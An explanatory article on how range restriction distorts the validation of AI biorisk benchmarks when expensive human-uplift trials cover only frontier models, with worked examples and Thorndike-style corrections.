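# Range restriction when expensive AI anchor studies cover only frontier models

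## Why anchor studies cover so few models, and why that matters

Companies that build large language models, and the outside groups that check their work, want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by coaching an untrained person through producing a virus. The cheaper of their two ways to find out is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed scoring rules. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* recently introduced 100 routine tasks in reading raw data from biological experiments. Once a benchmark exists, an evaluator can run it on every model that is still accessible.

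The expensive way to measure how much a model helps people is to put them in a laboratory, give some of them the model, and compare how far the two groups get. Nobody can do that for every model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which involved 153 novices and 39 four-hour sessions and found no significant difference in how many people in each group completed the main sequence of tasks.

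Evaluators rely on cheap tests and occasionally check them with an expensive study. But these studies nearly always use the strongest models available at the time. The link between test scores and real-world effects can look much weaker among a few strong models than across all models, and can even appear reversed. Statisticians call this range restriction.

### The terms, and eight invented models

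A *proxy* is a cheap test score, such as a benchmark result, used in place of an *outcome* that is harder to measure. An *anchor study* is an expensive, realistic study that measures the outcome for one or a few models, providing data points for checking the proxy.

The outcome of most interest here is *uplift*, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses it as a ratio, U, the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A U of 1 means the model didn't help, and a U of 2 means people did twice as well with it. Other researchers subtract the success rate without the model from the success rate with it.

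An *inability argument* is an argument that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Benchmarks used to support such arguments almost by themselves, because a model doing worse than experts on biology questions helped to rule out the danger. In a February 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial explained that this no longer works because by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anyone who still wants to argue from scores has to know how they translate into uplift, since a high score alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

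This example uses eight invented models. Four older ones score 10, 30, 50 and 70 on a biology benchmark, and they raise the share of novices who complete a laboratory task by 9, 11, 21 and 39 percentage points. This increase is the *uplift*. Four *frontier models*, the most capable available, score 84, 88, 92 and 96, with uplifts of 46, 40, 42 and 52 points. The best-fitting straight line through all eight has a *slope* of 0.5, meaning that uplift rises by half a point for each benchmark point. Every model lies exactly 4 points above or below the line, and this distance is the *residual scatter*.

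The correlation is 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Psychologists call the correlation between a proxy and its outcome a *validity coefficient*. On this evidence, the benchmark predicts the outcome very well.

Now suppose that trials exist only for the four frontier models. The best-fit line is the same, and each model is still 4 points away from it, but the correlation is only 0.49. The benchmark hasn't changed, but the scores now span 12 points instead of 86, so the same scatter is large compared with the differences in uplift that the benchmark can account for.

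By convention, r is the correlation in the narrow sample and R is the correlation in the *reference population*, the full set of cases that a conclusion is meant to cover (here, all eight models). The *restriction ratio*, u, is the standard deviation of the scores in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the reference population. In this example u is about 0.15, which is a severe restriction.

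If the top model is also removed, the remaining three have a correlation of −0.65 and a slope of −0.50, so better models appear to help people less. This last change is mostly due to chance, with only three points, but a narrow range of scores makes such chance results more likely. Three models from across the whole range, such as those scoring 10, 50 and 92, give a slope of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.99.

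### A proposal to forecast uplift from benchmarks

Trials on people take months, and new models arrive faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to close the gap by forecasting. They would take older models that have both a measured uplift and public benchmark scores, and fit a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark, holding the other scores fixed. For a new minor version of a model, developers could use the fitted equation to estimate uplift from benchmark scores without human participants. They would reserve the trials for spot checks and for any model whose forecast crosses a preset threshold. The predictors would be graduate-level biology exams and robust instruction-following for biological risk, and coding and exploit-writing tests for cyberattacks.

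It is a sensible idea, and it is hard to see what else could keep pace with releases, but a narrow range of models can spoil this kind of fit. There is also little data to fit. The same paper's survey of public studies lists nine evaluations. Five of them give an uplift ratio, and none gives ratios for more than three named models.

Both three-model sets come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, the ratios were 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. On reconstructing a virus, they were 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. It is encouraging that the later and larger models gave more help, but these are only four models from one company and one year. A regression with three benchmarks and three models has as many unknowns as equations, so it will normally fit perfectly whatever the trials found.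 A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks predict the trial results.

Pooling the studies is of limited help because the ratio varies with the trial as well as with the model. The bioweapons-planning trial that Anthropic published with the release of Sonnet 3.7 gave a ratio of 2.1 for that model, while the later trial on the same kind of task gave 1.5. That difference is as large as some of the differences between models that the regression is supposed to explain.

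### Why the anchors sit at the top

Anchor studies cover so few models mostly because they take so long. According to the February post for METR, the laboratory trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, whereas a company typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

Even evaluators who use no human participants are short of time. METR had ten business days of access for its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 (METR, 2026), and the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of such testing windows, quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. It also reports that the evaluator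 Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments would have taken too long to develop.

No laboratory trial can be finished in that time. Researchers planning one know that their model will be out of date by the time the results appear, so they have good reason to start with the newest one available. Hong and colleagues also gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as those models came out during the study.

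For the first model, a trial does not always cost more than a benchmark. The trial cost $1.9 million. The same post puts the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading biology benchmark, at an estimated $0.4 million and another, LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheaper for additional models, because re-running one costs little. The post's author argues that trials have some of this advantage too, since most of their costs are fixed and it is easy to give recruited participants one more model to use.

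That is true of access, but measuring uplift separately for each model requires a separate group of people for each. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 participants per group, based on forecasts of success that turned out to be too optimistic. Their AI group could switch freely among any models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Eight weeks of work by 153 people therefore produced one point on the scatter plot, and it isn't obvious which benchmark score to pair with it.

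People also want to know about the newest models because nobody has measured their risks. Hong and colleagues picked models with high scores on three biology benchmarks, which is reasonable for finding out how bad things could get but makes it harder to check whether the benchmarks predict anything.

Range restriction is *direct* when cases are selected for their proxy scores, and *indirect* when they are selected for something related to those scores, such as release date or the developer's reputation. The two kinds distort results differently and need different corrections. The AI trials have both, because their models were selected partly on benchmark scores and partly by choosing three leading companies.

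Smaller studies also tend to use strong models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared internet access alone with internet access plus OpenAI's o1. With only one model, it is impossible to calculate a correlation between model scores and outcomes. A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 for eight hours of work on speeding up a piece of AI training code. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. This is a useful comparison of the two models, but the correlation across two models with different scores and different outcomes is always exactly 1 or −1.

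Researchers can't always add weaker models later, because developers withdraw old models from their services and outsiders can then no longer run new trials on them. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, and anyone who wanted a deliberately weak anchor would probably have to start with those.

The range widens a little on its own over time. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 trial with colleagues for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that its models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, but it provides an anchor for weaker ones, which the field lacks. The post for METR proposes a new round of trials about every six months, which would slowly spread anchors along the scale. However, participants, tasks and people's skill with AI would also change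 between rounds, so a difference between the 2025 and 2027 anchors would not be due to the models alone.

Benchmarks also narrow the range of scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, uses the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time to measure how well a benchmark separates them. As the leading models approach full marks, that standard deviation shrinks towards zero. Two frontier models that score 96% and 97% may differ a good deal in how much they help a novice, but scores so close to the maximum can't show that difference.

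### Range restriction

Height helps in basketball, as anyone can confirm by watching a random group of adults play. Yet among professionals, the correlation between height and performance is trivial and sometimes negative, as Kell and Wai (2019) point out in a discussion of research on experts in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*. Nearly all professionals are tall because they have already been selected, so their heights vary too little to explain much of the variation in their performance. A short player who becomes a professional is also likely to be exceptional at something else, which can make the correlation negative. The professional statistics are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that height doesn't matter in basketball in general.

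This is an example of range restriction, in which a sample varies less than the population about which someone draws a conclusion. The restriction does not have to be extreme to affect a correlation. In *Restricted Range*, an online statistics lesson, the correlation between grip strength and a second measurement is 0.63 for all 147 workers but 0.47 for the 73 with the strongest grip.

Karl Pearson worked out the mathematics of range restriction in a 1903 paper on how natural selection changes the correlations between the organs of animals. Robert Thorndike's 1949 book *Personnel Selection* applied it to hiring, where an employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired. *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (Le and Schmidt, 2006) describes Thorndike's three correction equations as the best-known solutions to the problem. The equations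 estimate R from r and from how much the selection narrowed the sample. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) explains that the corrected correlation is less biased but has a larger standard error. Employers can often tolerate the larger error because they have hundreds of employees, whereas AI evaluators have three or four models.

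A weak correlation among frontier anchors therefore has at least two possible explanations. The benchmark may be useless for predicting uplift, or it may predict uplift well but not have been tested over a wide enough range of models. What to do next depends on which is right, because a low score might be reassuring only under the second explanation. Researchers therefore need to know whether a narrow range of models distorts only the correlation or also the slope and the scatter, and whether corrections designed for large samples of job applicants can undo the distortion with so few models.

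Even a successful correction may not be enough to support an inability argument. In the eight-model example, adding the older models back raises the correlation from 0.49 to 0.97, but every model is still 4 points from the line, so a forecast for any one of them is no more precise. Inability arguments are still plausible mostly for weaker models, which fall below all the anchors, and a forecast there assumes that the line stays straight beyond the anchors' range.

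## Theory when models are chosen by their proxy score

In the simplest form of direct restriction, evaluators run trials on the few models with the highest benchmark scores and use no other selection criterion. This lowers the correlation between proxy and outcome but doesn't change the slope or the residual scatter. It does make the estimate of the slope less precise, because the estimate is based on only a few scores that are close together.

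### Why the correlation falls and the line does not move

Start with a straight line plus an error:

outcome = a + b × proxy + error

Here a is the expected outcome at a score of zero, b is the slope, and the error is everything that affects the outcome but that the benchmark misses. We assume that at every score the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation, σ, called the residual scatter.

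The proxy and the error are unrelated, so their variances add. If the proxy has a standard deviation of S in the reference population, the variance of the outcome is b²S² + σ². The correlation is the standard deviation of the part that the proxy accounts for, divided by the standard deviation of the whole:

R = bS / √(b²S² + σ²)

If evaluators drop every model below a cut-off proxy score, they keep either all or none of the models at any given score. The average outcome at each remaining score is therefore still a + b × proxy, and the scatter around it is still σ. Mantz (2019) gives the same reason in *Coping with Selection Effects*, a guide for astronomers, whose telescopes detect only some objects. The guide explains that the data are complete at every value of the selection variable that appears in them.

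The only thing that has changed is the spread of the proxy, which shrinks from S to uS. The correlation among the remaining models is

r = buS / √(b²u²S² + σ²)

The numerator of this fraction shrinks in proportion to u, but the denominator shrinks more slowly because σ² stays the same, so r is smaller than R. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, describe the limiting case with body mass index (BMI) and waist size. If every patient had the same BMI, BMI could not explain any of the variation in waist size, and the correlation would be zero.

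Bland and Altman were responding to a study of 150 people with diabetes. The correlation between BMI and waist size was 0.85 overall but weak or absent among patients with a BMI between 25 and 35. Its authors concluded that measuring waists was especially important for those patients. Bland and Altman split a different sample into four BMI bands and found a lower correlation in every band than in the whole sample. They point out that the fitted line would be the same in each band, apart from random variation.

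Suppose that across a reference population of models, benchmark scores and uplift both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their correlation is 0.8. The slope is then 0.8 and the residual standard deviation is 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6. The evaluators run trials only on high-scoring models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3, so u is 0.3.

| | Reference population | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
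| Standard deviation of proxy | 10 | 3 |
| Slope | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation of the part of uplift that the proxy accounts for | 8 | 2.4 |
| Residual standard deviation | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of uplift | 10 | 6.5 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.37 |

Someone who saw only the anchors' correlation might drop the benchmark as a weak predictor. Employers and universities have long made this mistake. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people who have already passed it.

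Mantz shows that his result can fail when selection uses a noisy measurement. In his simulated survey, 1,419 of 10,000 galaxy clusters passed a cut-off on a noisy estimate of their mass. A fit that ignored the cut-off gave an intercept and slope that were clearly inconsistent with the true relation between mass and brightness. Benchmark scores are also noisy, so the result does not apply to a model's underlying ability. It does hold for the observed score, noise included, if evaluators fit the line with the same scores they used to choose the models. If they re-ran the benchmark and fitted the line with the new scores, the restriction would be indirect, because they would have selected the models on a related variable.

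### The standard correction

The correction becomes easier to follow with one rearrangement. Dividing the part of the outcome that the proxy accounts for by the residual scatter gives a signal-to-noise ratio, bS/σ, and the formula for R above implies that

R / √(1 − R²) = bS/σ

For the anchors, the same ratio is r / √(1 − r²) = buS/σ. Since b and σ are the same in both groups, the anchors' ratio is exactly u times the population's ratio. In the example the ratios are 0.4 and 1.33, and 0.4 divided by 0.3 is 1.33. Solving for R gives

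R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

This is Thorndike's Case II, the most widely used of his three equations. Le and Schmidt call it relatively simple to use because it needs only the correlation in the restricted sample and the degree of restriction. The version in the statistical software R, described in RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection*, takes the observed correlation and the two standard deviations of the predictor.

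With r = 0.371 and u = 0.3, r/u is 1.238 and the square root is 1.547, so the formula gives 1.238/1.547 = 0.8. It must give this value because the example satisfies the formula's assumptions exactly.

In random samples, the correction formula comes close to recovering the population correlation. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, simulated 5,000 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.60 and kept the half with the highest predictor scores. The correlation fell to 0.398, and the formula raised it to 0.577.

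*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses real scores from people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The correlation between the tests was 0.66 for everyone and 0.43 for those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, and u was 0.51. Putting 0.43 and 0.51 into Case II gives 0.68, slightly above the actual 0.66.

Case II assumes that trial results have a straight-line relationship with proxy scores, with equal scatter all along the line. It needs both assumptions because it applies the slope and scatter found among the anchors to models that have not been through a trial. For uplift, both look doubtful at the low end. Very weak models help nobody, so their uplift clusters near zero, and the line probably flattens there while the scatter shrinks.

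Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, show that the formula is still exact when slope and scatter both differ between the anchors and the reference population, as long as slope divided by scatter is the same in each. If that ratio is larger among the anchors, the formula overestimates the correlation, and if it is smaller, the formula underestimates it. The effects of a flatter line and a smaller scatter among weak models would therefore partly cancel. Gross and Fleischman warn that it may be hard to predict how far they cancel, and nobody can check without trials of weak models.

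*Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of how testing companies report their results, adds the assumptions that errors are independent of one another and, for statistical tests, normally distributed. Independence is questionable for AI models because two generations from the same developer share data and training methods. If the first gives more help than its score suggests, the second probably will too, so anchor studies of five related models provide less information than studies of five unrelated ones.

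The critique also objects that researchers prefer corrections that make their tests look better. It cites a report on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, that corrected for range restriction but dismissed the correction for shrinkage. Shrinkage is the drop in accuracy to expect when a fitted equation is applied to new data. The same objection would apply to anyone who fitted three benchmarks to three AI models and then corrected the result upwards for range restriction.

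### What a narrow range costs

The slope among the anchors is unbiased, meaning that it would average 0.8 over many repetitions of the trials. Any single set of anchors can still give a very different slope. The usual size of the error is the slope's standard error:

standard error of b = σ / (s√(n − 1))

Here n is the number of anchors and s is the standard deviation of their scores. With five anchors and a residual standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 6/(3 × 2) = 1.0 when s is 3, and 6/(10 × 2) = 0.3 when s is 10.

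An error of 1.0 is larger than the slope. If the errors are normally distributed, five narrow anchors will show a negative slope about one time in five, and five wide anchors about one time in 260, even though better models give more help.

Five anchors are very few in either case. The evaluators also have to estimate the scatter from the same five points, which widens the usual 95% interval to about 3.2 standard errors on each side. If the fitted slope were exactly right, the interval would run from −2.4 to 4.0 for the narrow anchors and from −0.15 to 1.75 for the wide ones, so even the wide anchors would not quite rule out a slope of zero.

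The precision of the scatter estimate depends on the number of anchors, not their spread, so a narrow range does not reduce it. The estimate is imprecise whether the range is narrow or wide. An estimate of 6 would have a 95% interval from about 3.4 to 22.

Adding anchors within the narrow band would make the slope estimate more precise but would not remove the bias in the uncorrected correlation. With a thousand such anchors, the slope's standard error would fall to about 0.06, while the uncorrected correlation would converge on 0.37. Matching the slope precision of five anchors from the wide range would take about 45 from the narrow band, which is more laboratory trials than anyone will run.

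Choosing the models differently would be much cheaper. Selection on the proxy leaves the slope unbiased whatever the rule, so evaluators can pick models from both ends of the scale and skip the middle. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, a report for the US Air Force, call the result range enhancement, because the sample varies more than the population does. With five anchors at a spread of 15, the correlation in the example would rise to 0.89, which overstates the benchmark's validity in the reference population. The slope would still average 0.8, and its standard error would fall to 0.2, so this design is the best of the three for estimating the slope. One weakness is that a curved relationship would be hard to detect without anchors in the middle.

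### Why a threshold decision does not need the correlation

A developer who uses a benchmark to argue that a model is safe needs to know whether the model's uplift could exceed some limit. Suppose the regression line predicts an uplift 12 points below the limit. If the residual standard deviation is 6, the limit is two standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2% if the errors are normal. This calculation uses only the regression line and the residual standard deviation, so the result is the same whether the developer reports a correlation of 0.37 or 0.8.

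*On Correlation and Prediction Interval Reduction* (2024) helps explain how such different correlations can occur with the same forecast. It converts a correlation ρ into the share by which a predictor narrows the range of likely outcomes, 1 − √(1 − ρ²). A predictor with a correlation of 0.8 narrows the range by 40%, and one with a correlation of 0.37 narrows it by only 7%.

In the example, a forecast made without the benchmark needs a range of about ±19.6 points to cover 95% of the reference population, but only ±12.7 points to cover 95% of the anchors, which vary less. A forecast made from the benchmark with a known line needs ±11.8 points in both groups. The correlation is lower among the anchors because it measures how much the benchmark improves on the forecast made without it, and that forecast was already fairly good for them.

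The calculation treats the line as known, but five anchors with a narrow range of scores are not enough to justify that. For a model scoring 10 points below the anchors' average, a standard error of 1.0 in the slope adds about 10 points of uncertainty to the forecast, which is more than the scatter around the line adds.

Correcting the correlation doesn't make the slope more certain. Case II adds only S, the spread of benchmark scores in the reference population, to the trial results, and anyone can calculate S from a public leaderboard without learning anything about uplift. The correction also carries over any error in the slope. Even with the correct scatter, the corrected correlation would be 0.95 if the fitted slope were one standard error too high, at 1.8, and −0.32 if it were one standard error too low.

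A corrected correlation can even make a forecast worse. Textbooks often give the slope as the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome and divided by that of the proxy. For the anchors, this is 0.37 × 6.5/3, or 0.8, which is the true slope. An analyst who used the corrected correlation of 0.8 but kept the anchors' standard deviations would get 1.7, more than twice the true slope. A line that steep through the anchors would predict far too little uplift for weaker models, making them look safer than they are.

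### When a corrected correlation is useful

The correction is useful for comparing proxies. Suppose one team validates benchmark A on models that cover the whole reference population and finds a correlation of 0.6. Another validates benchmark B on frontier models only, with u at 0.3, and finds a correlation of 0.37. Benchmark A looks better before correction, but the correction raises benchmark B's correlation to 0.8.

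The slopes aren't directly comparable because the two benchmarks use different scales. If both teams measured uplift in the same units, they could compare the residual scatter without correcting for range restriction. The scatter is 8 points for A and 6 for B when uplift has a standard deviation of 10 in the reference population. But if one trial reports a ratio and another a difference in percentage points, a correlation is the natural common scale because it has no units.

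Selection can also make the better of two proxies look like the worse one within a single study. Dunbar and Linn give an example in which a test used to select people has a correlation of 0.50 with later performance, and a second test, not used for selection, has a correlation of 0.45. Among people in the top 30% on the first test, the correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.33, and among the top 5%, to 0.21 and 0.30. The first test's correlation falls more because selecting on that test narrows its range most. Evaluators who choose models for their high scores on one biology benchmark, and then compare it with others, put that benchmark at the same disadvantage. Case II corrects the first test's correlation, but correcting the second test's correlation requires a formula for indirect restriction.

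The same authors argue that the armed forces need corrections as much to make correlations comparable as to make them accurate. They report results for trainees in nine Marine Corps clerical specialties, using a version of the correction that handles several selection tests at once. The aptitude score's correlation with course grades was 0.32 in an administrative course and 0.20 in a course on finance records. The finance trainees had been more tightly selected, and correcting to a national sample of young people raised the correlations to 0.56 and 0.65 respectively, reversing their order.

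Those corrected figures depend on the reference population. When Dunbar and Linn approximated a national sample without its lowest-scoring fifth, many of whom could not have enlisted, the corrected correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.57. For AI models the choice is even more open, since nobody has defined the population of all models. In the example with five anchors, the same trials, line and scatter give a corrected correlation of 0.55 if the reference population has a proxy spread of 5, 0.80 if the spread is 10, and 0.94 if it is 20. Adding a few dozen small, weak models to the leaderboard would raise the benchmark's apparent validity.

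Some researchers would rather not correct for range restriction. According to Carretta and Ree, Damos (1996) argued that the uncorrected correlation is usually the most accurate guide to how well a pilot test works in practice, because airlines never test an unselected population. Carretta and Ree reply that the right comparison group is everyone who applies. Both positions make sense for AI. If a company only wants to rank its next few frontier models, the range is narrow and 0.37 fairly describes how well the benchmark would rank them, but a claim about weaker models needs a wider reference population.

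Carretta and Ree also quote Linn and colleagues, who analysed more than 700 validity studies in 1981 and recommended routinely reporting corrected and uncorrected correlations together. For AI benchmarks, it would also make sense to report the slope, its standard error, the residual scatter and the spread of scores in the reference population. Readers could then work out the correlation for whatever range of models interests them.

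## Theory when models are chosen in other ways

Evaluators rarely choose models for a trial by benchmark score alone. They may choose the newest model, the one ranked highest for general capability, or the one that seems most able overall, a judgment that no single benchmark captures. They may also run a study because a model has already alarmed someone, or because it both scored well and looked alarming. All of these rules narrow the range of benchmark scores. Unlike selection on the score itself, they can also change the slope, and therefore any forecast for a weaker model.

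Take again the reference population in which benchmark scores and uplift both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The anchors look very different depending on how evaluators chose them:

| Evaluators select on | Standard deviation of that variable, as a share of its reference value | Correlation | Slope | Residual scatter | Correlation after Case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference population) | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6.0 | – |
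| Benchmark score | 30% | 0.37 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| General capability | 30% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 5.5 | 0.69 |
| True ability | 23% | 0.22 | 0.42 | 5.9 | 0.58 |
| Uplift | 30% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 0.53 |
| Benchmark score plus uplift | 30% | −0.10 | −0.10 | 4.2 | −0.24 |

These figures are for an unlimited number of anchors, so they contain no sampling error. They assume linear relationships with constant scatter, a general capability index that correlates at 0.8 with both benchmark scores and uplift, and benchmark scores in which 5% of the variance is noise.

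### General capability or release date

Suppose evaluators run trials on the models that rank highest on an index of general capability, and only later look up their biology scores. A model with a modest biology score is selected only if its general capability is unusually high for that score. If general capability also helps novices, for instance because the model is better at reading photographs of their equipment, this model will give more uplift than others with the same biology score. Models with high biology scores can be selected without this advantage. The fitted line is therefore too high at low biology scores, and its slope falls from 0.80 to 0.52.

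Here x is the proxy, y is the outcome and z is the variable that evaluators select on. Selection on z leaves the slope of y on x unchanged only if z adds no information about y once x is known, which means that R_yz = R_xy × R_xz. In the example, R_yz is 0.8 and the product is 0.64, so selection flattens the slope.

If R_yz were smaller than the product, the slope would be steeper, rising to 1.04 at an R_yz of 0.5. This could happen if companies put their strictest safeguards on their most capable models and the trial left those safeguards on. Overestimating the slope is the more dangerous error because it makes weaker models look safer than they are.

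Thorndike's Case III corrects the correlation when evaluators know z:

R_xy = [r_xy + r_xz r_yz k] / √[(1 + r_xz² k)(1 + r_yz² k)], with k = 1/u_z² − 1

The three lower-case correlations come from the anchors, and u_z is the restriction ratio of the selection variable. In the example, r_xy is 0.521, r_xz and r_yz are both 0.371, and k is 10.1, so the formula gives 1.91/2.39 = 0.80. If z is the proxy itself, r_xz is 1 and the formula reduces to Case II.

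Indirect selection usually lowers a correlation less than direct selection does. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with three variables, x, y and z, that all correlate 0.50 with one another. Keeping the top half on x lowers the correlation between x and y to 0.33, while keeping the top half on z lowers it only to 0.41. But Case II corrects too little when selection is indirect, as it does in the table. *Implications of direct and indirect range restriction for meta-analysis methods and findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) argues that restriction is indirect in most data sets and that researchers had been applying the correction for direct restriction anyway.

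Case III is rare in practice because researchers seldom have a number for z. Le and Schmidt point out that employers choose people on recommendation letters and personal impressions, and that some people select themselves. AI evaluators can get values for z more easily if they choose models by a fixed rule, since release dates and capability rankings are public. When evaluators pool trials that each used the newest models available in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the release dates vary widely, but the models' ages at the time of their trials do not. u_z therefore has to be calculated from age at trial rather than release date.

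### Selection on several variables at once

Karl Pearson's formulas handle one selection variable, and in 1943 D. N. Lawley extended them to any number. His method, often called the Pearson–Lawley or multivariate correction, starts with a regression of every other variable on all the selection variables. It assumes that selection leaves the regression lines and the scatter around them unchanged. The analyst then replaces the anchors' variances and covariances for the selection variables with those of the reference population, and estimates what the other variances and correlations would be in that population.

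Carretta and Ree recommend this method whenever selection involves two or more variables, and note that it doesn't require deciding which variables were selected directly and which indirectly. For AI, public leaderboards can supply the reference population's benchmark figures, but anchors are harder to find. If evaluators selected on three benchmarks, the regression requires at least four models with anchors. With exactly four, it fits perfectly and gives no information about scatter.

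The method's logic applies to the proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues to hold trials for models whose forecast uplift crosses a threshold. The forecast depends only on benchmark scores, so the proposal selects models on those scores rather than on the outcome. If the analyst later fits a regression that includes every benchmark used in the forecast, selection does not bias its coefficients. If the analyst drops one of those benchmarks, it becomes a hidden z and the slopes of the others can shift.

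### Underlying ability

A benchmark score is partly noise, because a different set of questions or another run would give a slightly different result. Psychologists call the repeatable part the *true score*. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from differences in true scores.

Company staff who have used a model for weeks and seen dozens of test results can judge its ability better than any one benchmark can measure it, so when they choose the strongest models they come close to selecting on true ability. Suppose that, across all models, a benchmark's scores have a true variance of 95 and a noise variance of 5, so its reliability is 95/100, or 0.95. If selection leaves a true variance of 5 among the anchors, the noise variance is still 5, so the reliability drops to 0.5 and half the variance in the anchors' scores is noise.

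The slope on the observed score equals the slope on true ability multiplied by the score's reliability. In the example, the slope on true ability is 0.84 in both groups. The slope on the score is 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.80 in the reference population, but 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 among the anchors. Carretta and Ree cite a 1987 result by Mendoza and Mumford that indirect restriction flattens regression slopes in this way unless the predictors are perfectly reliable.

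For a model scoring 10 points below another, the anchors' line predicts 4.2 points less uplift, and the line for all models predicts 8 points less. The anchors' flatter line overestimates what weak models can do. This is the more cautious error, but it makes a correct inability argument harder to support.

Since selection leaves the noise variance alone, the two reliabilities and the restriction ratio determine one another. *Indirect Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives the relation as

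u_x = √[(1 − reliability in the reference population) / (1 − reliability among the anchors)]

Here that is √(0.05/0.5), or 0.32. Evaluators who re-run a benchmark several times on each anchor can use this as a check. If the anchors' reliability is much higher than the formula implies, noise influenced their scores less than it would have under selection on true ability.

Hunter and colleagues worked out a correction for this situation, which researchers often call Case IV. It needs no information about the selection variable, only the reliabilities and u_x. The procedure has three steps:

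1. Work out how much selection narrowed the true scores. With a reference reliability of 0.95, this is u_T = √[(u_x² − 0.05)/0.95], which gives 0.23 in the example. It is always smaller than u_x unless the test is perfectly reliable.
2. Remove the effect of noise from the anchors' correlation by dividing it by the square root of their reliability. The observed 0.22 becomes 0.31. (If the outcome is noisy too, the analyst also divides by the square root of its reliability.)
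3. Apply Case II with u_T in place of u_x. This gives 0.82 for the correlation between uplift and true ability, and multiplying by √0.95 turns it back into 0.80 for the observed score.

Case II alone gives 0.58. The order of the steps matters, and Carretta and Ree note that the correct order reverses when selection was on the observed score.

The first step fails if u_x² is smaller than the noise share of the variance, because the formula then requires the square root of a negative number. For the four frontier models in the opening example, u was about 0.15, so Case IV would work only for a benchmark with a reliability above about 0.98. Selection on true ability cannot by itself make observed scores vary less than their noise, so a failure means that evaluators selected on the score, that the reliability estimate is too low, or that a few anchors happened to have similar scores.

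Case IV also assumes that whatever evaluators selected on affects the outcome only through the ability the benchmark measures. Le and Schmidt calculated what happens when this is false under 648 combinations of conditions, with no sampling error. In one set of conditions, the true correlation was 0.60, the test's reliability was 0.70 and selection kept the top tenth. When the assumption held, Case IV gave exactly 0.60 and Case II gave 0.46. When the selection variable's correlation with the outcome was 50% higher than the assumption allows, Case IV gave 0.33 and Case II gave 0.22.

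Le and Schmidt conclude that Case IV is the better choice for indirect restriction even when its assumption fails. However, they tested violations in only one direction, where the selection variable is more closely related to the outcome than the assumption allows. Case IV would correct too much if the violation were in the opposite direction. The safeguards example violates the assumption in that direction, so the more cautious correction might be closer to the truth there.

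### The outcome itself

Researchers run some studies because a model has already looked dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that funders offer small, fast grants for urgent investigations when frontier models show unexpected jumps in capability. These grants are a sensible use of safety money, but the studies they fund would mostly cover models that did more than their scores predicted.

In the table, selection on uplift gives a correlation of 0.37, exactly the same as selection on the benchmark score. But the slope falls from 0.80 to 0.17. A model with a low score gets into the sample only if it gives far more help than its score suggests, while a model with a high score can get in with an ordinary result for its score. At low scores the errors no longer average zero, and the line tilts towards the horizontal. The slope among the anchors is

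b × u_y² / [1 − R²(1 − u_y²)]

where b is the slope in the reference population and u_y is the restriction ratio of the outcome. With a b of 0.8, an R of 0.8 and a u_y of 0.3, this is 0.072/0.418, or 0.17. The residual scatter also shrinks, from 6 points to 2.8, so the forecasts look more precise than they are. Nobody could detect any of this from the correlation.

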